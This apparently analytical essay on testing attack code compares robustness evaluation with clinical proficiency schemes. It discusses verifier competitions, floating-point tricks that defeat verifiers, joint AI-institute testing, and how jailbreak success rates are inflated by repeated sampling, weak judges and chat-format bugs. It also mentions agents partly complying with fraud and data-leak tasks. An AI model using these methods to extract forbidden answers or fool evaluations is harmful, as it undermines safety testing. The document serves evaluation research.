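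When two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it. The organisers run the submitted input through the network in a fixed software environment, and the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted a counterexample from just outside the limits, and both could count as right.

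The organisers still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's output, because different software may compute slightly different values. A counterexample that needs this tolerance scores points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a rival that claims a proof. A proficiency test for attack code could adopt the same rules almost unchanged.

The penalty had a large effect in 2026. On a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, the verifier NeuralSAT answered 963 correctly and 86 incorrectly, which gave it −3,270 points and a score of zero for that set. Agate, an early prototype, had the worst record, with 955 wrong answers. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

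These figures count only errors that somebody could demonstrate. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 problems in a set involving vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and received full marks. No other tool claimed more than 123. ACT may have been right, but the designers of the set had removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so there was no known counterexample to test its claim against. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou also claimed to have proved every problem in a vision transformer set, and its result later turned out to be unsound.

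### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

That episode helped motivate Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) to build *SoundnessBench*, which tests whether verifiers miss planted counterexamples. The team trained 26 small networks on random data, mostly images of 5 × 5 pixels, and chose ten points for each network to misclassify. The training rewarded each network for misclassifying those points by a small margin and for resisting attacks everywhere else. The team also included ordinary inputs so that a developer could not assume every claim of safety was false.

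Zhou and colleagues then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps. Of the 260 planted points, 206 survived as hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they examined closely, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the regions an attack had to hit were tiny.

Three well-known verifiers reported proofs that some inputs with hidden counterexamples were safe. In one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for all nine such inputs. Both relied on the same software package, which mishandled a layer that averages neighbouring values. The package was written as if the averaging window always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. The developers have since fixed this. A provider that checked one of these verifiers against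 the other would have found that they agreed on all nine inputs, so providers should use verifiers that do not share code for calculating bounds.

Zhou and colleagues note that Zimmermann and colleagues had a different purpose and did not try to hide their planted inputs from strong attacks. Most of the hidden counterexamples would be too hard for a proficiency test, because every participant would miss them and the results would not distinguish one group from another. But they do show that agreement between the best standard attacks does not guarantee safety, at least in networks trained to mislead those attacks.

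VNN-COMP now includes problems of this kind. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of 60 problems and made one error, while NeuralSAT made eight errors. For another set, SAT ReLU, the designer generated 50 logical formulas that some combination of true and false values satisfies and 50 that none satisfies, and converted each into a small network. An input that breaks the required property exists only if the formula can be satisfied. The set therefore contains positive and negative controls that do not depend on any verifier, though the networks do not resemble an image classifier. Four tools solved all 100 problems, and a deliberately simple one gave 14 wrong answers.

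A more general remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### When arithmetic undermines a proof

A correct proof may still not apply to the program that participants attack. Verifiers usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations also affects the result, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs.

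*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradicted the conclusions of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled all the verifiers they tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still describe a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

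A provider that trains its own models should not face the deliberate version of this problem. Ordinary rounding could still cause an unfair result if an image is safe by a very small margin, since a participant might find an adversarial input that works on one computer but not on another. The provider can reduce this risk by using only images that a verifier has proved safe for a slightly larger budget and with some margin in the scores. It should also specify the software it will use to check every claimed success, as VNN-COMP does.

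### How large the models can be, and whether they are realistic

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, but this figure overstates what verifiers can do, because some of the network's 18 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Difficulty depends on the network's type, training and size, and on the perturbation budget.

| Image classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Problems settled by the best tool |
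|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, from one pixel to the whole image | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200, leaving out ACT |

The designers of the last three sets removed the easiest problems, so verifiers would settle a larger share of ordinary test images than of the problems in these sets. Even so, the transformers are tiny and the perturbation budget is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Researchers still test new methods on small problems. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and allows 150 seconds per input for methods that split into cases.

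Models that verifiers can handle may also be poor substitutes for the defences that researchers want to evaluate, which is the same worry as commutability in blood samples. Many were trained specially to make proofs easier. The CIFAR-10 model that a verifier almost completely settled at 8/255 classifies only 57.19% of unattacked images correctly. Ordinary PGD may also work unusually well on such models. Like the ordinary classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, a small verified network could easily fail to reveal the fault that makes libraries discard successful adversarial images.

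Planted inputs are more realistic in this respect, because they keep the layers that interfere with the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues were able to apply their test to k-winners-take-all and to defences with random behaviour. But the two-class model is still easier or harder to attack than the original, depending on where the boundary lies, and defences without an ordinary last layer need their own version of the test. There is no equally simple way to make negative controls. Planting an adversarial input in an unusual new defence involves only one point, but ruling out all adversarial inputs requires a verifier that can handle every part of the defence.

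## Language models: joint tests by government institutes and the problem of comparing jailbreak rates

Nobody can prove what the correct score on a safety test should be for Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model with about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verifiers' competition. Government institutes have instead tested the same models separately and compared their results. Most of these exercises did not involve attacks, but the institutes ran into similar faults in software and scoring.

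### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B on public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this as a pilot to teach the institutes how to test jointly. The institutes knew that some of the question sets were too easy to distinguish between good models, but they were more interested in the testing procedure than in the model.

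One set, GSM8K, contains school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it write out its reasoning. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8 ± 0.6% and the US 96.4 ± 0.5%.

Chance cannot explain the gap between Singapore's score and the US score, which is almost seven times the combined standard error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The institutes shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could write. For example, a program that searches for "1200" may miss "$1,200", and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the correction, Singapore's score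 was 96.2%.

A program that misses a correct answer resembles the attack libraries that discard a success by returning only their last image.

The UK and US results still differed by 1.6 points. Dividing this by the combined uncertainty, as in a zeta or E_n score, gives

$$\frac{96.4-94.8}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.6^2}}\approx 2.05$$

The network's report does not define its ± values, but they are almost certainly standard errors. The standard error for a share *p* of correct answers to *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 0.61 points for the UK and 0.51 for the US. The result is therefore a zeta score just past the warning limit of 2. If the ± values were expanded uncertainties, it would be an E_n score of twice the permitted maximum of 1, which is a failure.

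The warning may be stronger than it looks, because the formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If both institutes used the same 1,319 questions, a question that the model got wrong in one test was probably one it got wrong in the other too. The UK's score corresponds to about 69 wrong answers and the US's to about 48. Suppose the model got 30 questions wrong in both tests. Then it got 39 wrong only in the UK's test and 18 only in the US's, and the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. An organiser with the results for each question could calculate this figure exactly.

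The worked examples are an obvious possible cause of the disagreement. The US and Singapore used the same eight, and their final scores are only 0.2 points apart, while the UK apparently used others. Without an assigned value, however, the score shows only that two institutes' results differ, not which result is closer to the truth.

The spread was wider on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The F1 score gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.

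| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US results differ by 19 times their combined uncertainty, although neither institute had made a mistake. They had deliberately written different prompts to see how much this mattered, and the US had spent extra time improving its own. The ± values cover only the chance variation in which questions are in the set. A calibration laboratory whose result changed this much between two acceptable procedures would have to include the change in its stated uncertainty. A provider could avoid the problem by requiring every participant to use the same prompt, or it could ask for the highest score that each participant can get. These are different measurements, so the provider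 would have to state in the instructions which one it wants.

### The exercises of 2025

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, which are language models that use tools such as a code interpreter to carry out multi-step tasks. Its results came out in July 2025, and the full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

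One strand examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests itself, while other institutes translated the tasks and graded the agents' behaviour, so the exercise compared graders more than laboratories. Two AI models also graded each task. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, but some of the AI graders passed it.

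People also disagreed with each other about borderline cases. The summaries of shared results differ slightly too. Canada's chapter gives one agent's pass rate on the English tasks as 57.1%, and France's gives it as 60%. The gap may come from different ways of counting tasks that nobody could assess.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the second strand, which tested two open models on cybersecurity puzzles. They used 79 tasks from Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random a model's output is.) Each institute then varied different settings. The analysis combines their runs to compare models and settings rather than institutes.

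Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and small changes to the prompt or the tools had no significant effect. But raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, does the same. The detailed analysis is more credible because it gives the scores and a plausible reason for the difference, which is that Model F had two other settings that restricted how varied its output could be, so the same temperature was not an equivalent setting for both models.

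Some of the test items were faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another task, and in the example the team examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Institutes using these items could agree perfectly on success rates that were too low, so a provider would need to check that every task is solvable before sending it out.

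### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

An exercise from June 2026 came closer to an independent comparison. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how the Singapore and Korea institutes tested whether three agents would leak private data during 12 routine tasks, such as processing a refund or welcoming a new employee. Each institute designed six of the tasks and ran all 12. They used the same agents and AI judge, but each built its own software. Each agent was run ten times per task.

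The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

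Five of the six pairs agree to within five points. In the sixth, agent B on Singapore's scenarios succeeded in 35 of 60 runs with one program and 21 of 60 with the other. By a simple calculation, the gap is 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce at least one gap that large in about one in twenty sets of six comparisons, so the difference is probably real. Almost all of it comes from whether the agent did the task correctly, since the agent was fully safe in all 60 runs with Singapore's software and 59 of the 60 with Korea's.

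For Korea's scenarios, Singapore left out 17 runs that reached its limit on the number of steps. Counting these as failures brings the results even closer together. The three agents then succeeded in 12, 20 and 10 of 60 runs with Singapore's software, and in 12, 19 and 11 with Korea's.

However, an agent can behave differently in two laboratories' tests and still get similar totals. When agent C worked on Korea's scenarios, the judge marked 2.5% of the safety criteria as not applicable with Singapore's software and 19.1% with Korea's, usually because the agent had never reached the step at which it could leak anything. An organiser that compared only agent C's final percentages would have missed this difference.

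Both institutes used the same judge, so comparing their results would not reveal its errors. They therefore had people check a tenth of the runs. The judge agreed with the human checkers on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was much higher than in 2025, partly because the criteria were narrower. For example, the judge had to decide whether any email contained an API key (a password used by software) rather than "sensitive information". Counting single criteria also makes agreement look higher than counting whole runs, for which the figure in Singapore's sample was 91.7%.

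### How these exercises differ from a proficiency test

None of these exercises had an assigned value or a rule for deciding who failed. The participants coordinated openly. In the pilot, their technical staff met every week, and in 2025 Singapore ran most of one strand for everybody. ISO/IEC would probably class the exercises as method trials, since the institutes wanted to learn which procedures work.

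Open coordination suited that purpose because the shared logs revealed the cause of Singapore's faulty mathematics result, whereas a bad score would have shown only that something was wrong. Still, a result that an institute corrects after seeing the others' answers is weak evidence of how well it performs alone. For a proficiency test, the informative figure would be 89.9%, because Singapore might have published it if nobody else had tested the model. The organisers of the kilogram comparison kept India's result independent by withholding the size and direction of the discrepancy.

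The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating any large discrepancy. This check would have caught Singapore's error. But it has the same weakness as a consensus value, because evaluators will look for faults only in results that differ from the published score, even when that score is wrong.

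The guide does not cover adversarial tests. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### One attempt or a hundred

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model comply with a request that it should refuse. The attack success rate is usually the share of forbidden requests for which the jailbreak worked, but papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this difference alone makes many published comparisons meaningless.

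If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
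| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. A paper by Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method generated only one. These figures therefore don't show whether the new method is better.

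The average success rate alone is not enough to correct for differences in the number of attempts. Suppose that with some settings a model always complies with 20 of 100 forbidden requests and never with the other 80. With other settings, it has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. A single attempt per request gives a success rate of about 20% in both cases. With 49 attempts, the rate stays at 20% in the first case and rises to almost 100% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in two Llama 2 models. As they made the answers more random, the rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for 49 attempts rose.

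They also measured how often repetition alone succeeded. Using settings that made the answers vary widely, they put 160 supposedly harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model, also with about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Any test of jailbreak code should still include plain repetition as a control, as the planted-input test for image attacks includes a random search.

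Random answers also change how to interpret a success. One valid success shows that an ordinary image classifier can be fooled, however long the search took. But a language model that chooses its words at random may eventually produce almost any answer, so a forbidden answer is little evidence of a weakness unless the number of attempts is known. The query budget has to include that number.

### Who decides that an attack worked

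A program can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but checking an attack on a language model requires judging whether the answer complied with the request. Researchers usually leave this to an AI judge, which may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions.

Let α be the true success rate of an attack, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the measured rate will on average be

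$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are equally easy to attack and a judge that correctly grades 80% of the answers from each. The table applies their percentages to 100 answers from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
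| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks much safer, but the only difference is how well the judge reads its answers. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so reporting it would not have revealed the problem.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, two papers from 2026, recommend correcting a measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes the false successes but does not restore the ones that the judge missed. Here it would give 38% for model A and 45% for model B, so the two would still look different. If an organiser knows both error rates for each model, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

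$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}$$

For model A, *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16, so the true rate is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, or 50%. For model B, *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30, and the true rate is also 50%. To find *t* and *f*, people have to grade a sample of answers from every model, including answers that the judge marked as failures.

Real judges can differ far more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four of them, a trained classifier and three general language models, on 596 answers that people had already graded. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, while the language models flagged between 6% and 65%. Of all the answers the classifier flagged, 83.5% were harmful. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would count about 117 successes, including false positives, the least sensitive language model 6 or 7, and the most sensitive between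 69 and 80. Two groups using different judges could therefore run identical attack code on the same model and report success rates that differ by a factor of more than ten.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and concluded that on average they did only slightly better than chance. However, to save labour, the team labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The result therefore shows that judges are poor at telling real successes from convincing false ones, but not that they do little better than chance on ordinary answers.

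False successes add up over repeated attempts, just as real ones do. Suppose a model never complies with a forbidden request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as compliant. If these errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts per request will have a measured success rate of 63%. One of the methods in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts. These errors inflate the success rate, as an over-budget attack on images does, and taking the best result of several groups would inflate it further. A provider would need to collect the model's answers and have people check the reported successes.

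Even when people grade the answers, every laboratory in a round must use the same rule for what counts as a successful attack, and more than one rule is defensible. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A group concerned with practical danger might count the same answer as a failed attack.

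### Requests, chat formats and budgets

The choice of forbidden requests also affects the measured jailbreak rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as prohibited political activity under OpenAI's rules. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case, and that seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and treated them as evidence that the models' safeguards had failed.

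Chat formats cause less visible errors. Before a chat model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one text, with markers to show where each turn begins and ends. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a set of tools for testing language models, reports that common software sometimes leaves out these markers or uses a different format from the developer's. Some formats also insert the current date, so the same test can give a different result on another day. Existing code had several faults in how it handled chat formats and tokens, which made its attacks weaker. When the team corrected these faults, the measured success rate rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same model, requests and attack algorithm.

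Another fault can produce successes that break the limits. Some attack programs choose tokens directly, but a user can send only text, which the model's software divides into tokens by fixed rules. A program may therefore report a success for a sequence of tokens that no text would produce. Earlier code checked for this, but it examined the parts of a conversation separately and missed sequences that change when the parts are joined. In 3,000 runs of one attack, the new check rejected 2% more of the candidate inputs, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of these additional rejected inputs. A provider could catch such cases by accepting only text and running the model itself.

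Results can also depend on how many conversations the computer processes at once, as they did for one of the image attacks in AttackBench. *AdversariaLLM* compared answers generated in batches with answers generated one at a time, with no randomness in the choice of words. For one Llama 3.1 model, the two sets of answers were identical 19% of the time with standard software and 71% with the corrected software. Even careful groups may therefore disagree about individual requests, and a provider should allow for this when setting the tolerance.

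Language models have no natural equivalent of a perturbation budget. An attacker can usually write whatever text they like, so there is little reason to limit how far it departs from the original request. *AdversariaLLM* instead records how many times an attack runs the model, how long it takes and how much computation it uses. It counts the resources used to prepare an input separately from those used to try it.

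Two attacks that run a model almost the same number of times can pose very different threats. Suppose one attack runs the model 500 times to prepare an input and then submits it once, while another does no preparation and submits 500 requests. Somebody with a private copy of the model could use either, but a commercial service would notice the second much more easily. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests for grading. A proficiency test would therefore need separate limits for preparation and attempts, and participants would have to report both counts.

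## What changes when the circulated item is a model

Circulating a model instead of a blood sample removes some problems for the provider and creates others. The table compares the two kinds of item. Every row except the last assumes that participants can download the model.

| | Blood sample | Model | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Vials may differ | Files are identical, but computers may run them differently | Favourable |
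| Ageing | The sample spoils or runs out | The file lasts, but the answers leak | Mixed |
| Result | A number | A number and the altered inputs behind it | Favourable |
| Direction of error | Too high or too low | Valid attacks can only make robustness look too high | Mostly favourable |
| Independence | Many instruments and reagents | A few shared code libraries | Unfavourable |
| Skill | One method, repeated daily | A new attack for each new defence | Unfavourable |
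| Control (hosted models) | The laboratory holds the sample | A company holds the model and can change it | Unfavourable |

### Identical files on different machines

As with a data file, every participant gets an exact copy of the model and can confirm this by comparing hashes. But the outputs can still differ slightly, because the file only specifies a calculation, and rounding and the order of additions can vary when it is run.

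This rarely matters for image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one classifier on processors ranging from a Raspberry Pi to a desktop computer. In 32-bit arithmetic, every pair of processors compared gave the same labels for all 1,000 images. Shin then used a version compressed to 8-bit integers, a common way to fit models onto small devices. Processors with different routines for integer arithmetic agreed on only 958 to 965 images. Accuracy barely changed, because the labels that became correct roughly offset those that became wrong. Two groups could confirm that their copies had the same accuracy and still miss that the copies disagreed on roughly 40 images.

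One Qualcomm chip did not apply the scaling factors stored in a compressed model. The model's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, and the software gave no error message. An attack run on that chip would have appeared to succeed on almost every image, because the model was already misclassifying nearly all of them.

Attacked images have more fragile labels than ordinary ones, because an attack moves an image towards the boundary between two classes. To test an extreme case, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, adjusted images until the model's two highest confidences were almost equal, aiming for a difference of one part in 100 million. They then compared the labels on different types of processor. The label depended on the processor for 48 of 100 handwritten digits, 12 of 100 pictures of clothing and 3 of 100 CIFAR-10 images.

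An attack that looks for the smallest successful change tends to stop near the decision boundary, whereas PGD usually goes well past it. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference is harmless when the model's margin is large. A provider could therefore require the model to score the wrong class higher by a fixed margin on every successful image, and that margin could be small. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, the search for images that contradicted a verifier succeeded in all 35 cases with a margin below 0.00000083, but not in every case above that.

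The order of additions can also vary on a single graphics processor, depending on what else it is running. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied this in graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. They searched for background jobs that would produce an unfavourable order, and reported that ignoring the effect could overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. In their table, this attack lowers the number of correct answers from 316 to 303 out of 500, a drop of only 2.6 percentage points. The drop also depended on choosing the background job deliberately. Average accuracy hardly changed when the team repeated the calculation 10,000 times without a background job, so the effect should be small in an honest round.

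Language models are much more sensitive, because they generate text one token at a time and an early difference affects everything that follows. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most probable token, so in theory their answers should have been identical. But in one pair of runs, the most probable token changed from "know" (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") to "have" (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

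In a common 16-bit format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations. The set has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to 0 on the smaller set and 0.12 points on the larger one.

Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits but calculating in 32. A provider could also specify the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical outputs on different GPUs of the same architecture, but not across architectures. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that removes the differences between architectures too.

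Software versions also matter. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors, which give no warning, in two popular programs for running language models. In 43.8% of the reports, the model wrote plausible text but did worse on standard tests. Only about 19.4% of the errors came purely from rounding. Most of the others were presumably ordinary bugs, which an update can introduce or remove.

Participants can catch many of these problems before a round starts by running a few supplied inputs and comparing the outputs with the provider's. For attack code, they should compare gradients as well as labels. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared 87,840 models on accelerators from several makers, found that one routine for computing gradients appeared to give wrong results on one platform. Such a fault could weaken an attack without changing any of the model's predictions. A laboratory that receives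 a vial has no comparable way to check it, so on balance the scheme benefits from circulating a model instead.

### Leaked answers and software that stops running

A model file does not spoil, but the software it needs can stop working. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences, selected 211 papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. A provider that wants to reuse an unusual defence should therefore store the whole software environment with the model.

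Leakage is harder to prevent. As with IBSI's public test files, participants who know the answers can tune their code to match them, here by adjusting the loss, number of steps and starting points. They can also hide an attack that exceeds its budget by not reporting successes on images they know to be safe.

AI agents make such tuning much easier. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents whose new attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that some benchmarks lose much of their meaning once agents can optimise against them directly. But the new attacks also worked on other models, so tuning to a test can bring real improvements. A provider would have to use a model that the participants had not seen to find out whether it has. Defences can be tuned to a fixed test too, which is partly why RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders as well as running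 AutoAttack.

Mądry and colleagues limited leakage in a public contest, the *MNIST challenge* (2017), by keeping the model's weights secret at first. They published the training code and a hash of the hidden file so contestants could later confirm that nobody had swapped the model. Contestants had to design their attacks on substitute models, and the best attack left the hidden model with 92.76% accuracy. After the organisers released the weights, PGD with 50 restarts cut its accuracy to 89.62%. Secret weights would therefore be unsuitable for testing gradient-based attack code, which needs access to the real model.

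A provider can instead train a new model for each round and keep only the answers secret until the deadline. But a participant with the weights can run a public verifier to learn which images are safe, much as a laboratory might send its blood sample to a better laboratory. The provider could forbid this but would struggle to detect it.

### Results that the provider can check

When a laboratory measures glucose, the provider receives a number and cannot inspect the measurement itself, but a group that attacks a classifier can send back the altered images. In the *MNIST challenge*, each entry was a file of 10,000 altered digits, which the organisers could score without seeing the attack code. They ran a script that checked whether every pixel was within 0.3 of its original value and inside the valid range. They then calculated the model's accuracy and sent the contestant the model's label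 for each image.

The biggest advantage of circulating a model is probably that the check removes false successes from the results, whatever their cause. But the provider also needs each group's list of successes from before the check to find out which groups have faulty code. Otherwise, a group whose code accepts changes of any size would appear to have a weak attack.

Some attacks will succeed by such a small margin that the result depends on the hardware or software used to check it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, with and without a tolerance of 0.000001, because some counterexamples stopped working on different hardware. The stricter 2026 rules specified the checking software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline decisions repeatable, not valid for every implementation. The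 provider has to choose a rule for these cases in advance and apply it to all participants.

Returned images also cannot show which program produced them. A participant could run a stronger attack than it normally uses, just as a laboratory can take special care with a test sample.

### Errors in one direction

A group that finds an unusually low robust accuracy can prove that result by sending the other groups valid adversarial images that their attacks missed. In contrast, when India's institute disagreed with the other institutes about the mass of a kilogram, its measurement alone could not have proved them wrong, even if it had been right.

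In the *MNIST challenge*, the model's lowest recorded accuracy under attacks with access to its weights fell from 89.62% in November 2017 to 88.00% in August 2021. Each new record replaced the previous one without any need for a consensus. The record had already reached 88.06% by February 2019, and the improvement after that amounted to six images out of 10,000. This suggests that the true value is not much lower, but does not prove it, because later attacks may all have missed the same images.

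An ordinary z-score would be unsuitable because it treats results above and below the assigned value alike. If the assigned value is the best known result, a lower result backed by valid images means that the provider's value was too high, and the provider should correct it and rescore the other participants. If the assigned value comes from a proof, a lower result means that either some successes are false or the proof does not hold for the program that participants attacked, and the provider can check the returned images to find out which.

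One-sided errors also have the disadvantage that they do not cancel in an average, whereas laboratories' biases in other tests can partly cancel. Weak attacks all understate the success rate, so the provider has to use the best valid result instead. This rule works less well for language models, because random answers and unreliable judges can push a success rate in either direction.

### Groups that share code

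Clinical laboratories that use the same instrument may share its errors, so peer grouping can hide those errors. The problem is worse for research groups because many of them run attacks from the same few libraries.

Suppose that an adversarial version of an image exists and that each attack has a 20% chance of missing it. If five groups use attacks whose errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five run the same code with the same settings and no randomness, the chance is still 20%, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than one group's result.

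Laboratories can share a fault even when they use different libraries. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used libraries had the same fault, which discards successful images found before the last step. It appeared in CleverHans's separate versions for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three systems for building neural networks, and in all three of ART's versions. The programmers probably worked from the same published algorithm, which describes how to take each step but not which image to keep.

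A provider could partly deal with this by asking participants which library, version and settings they used. It could then compare results by library, using peer groups to find shared faults rather than excuse them. If everyone who used one library missed the same planted inputs, the library would be the likely cause. This works only if the provider knows the answers independently, because a best-known value would include any fault common to every group.

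### Passing on one model and failing on the next

A clinical laboratory measures glucose in test samples by the same method it uses for patients. A pass for glucose applies only to glucose, and the US scheme grades potassium separately. A provider of tests for attack code could likewise limit a pass to one kind of model and perturbation budget. But researchers most need reliable evaluations of new defences, which may not fit any existing category.

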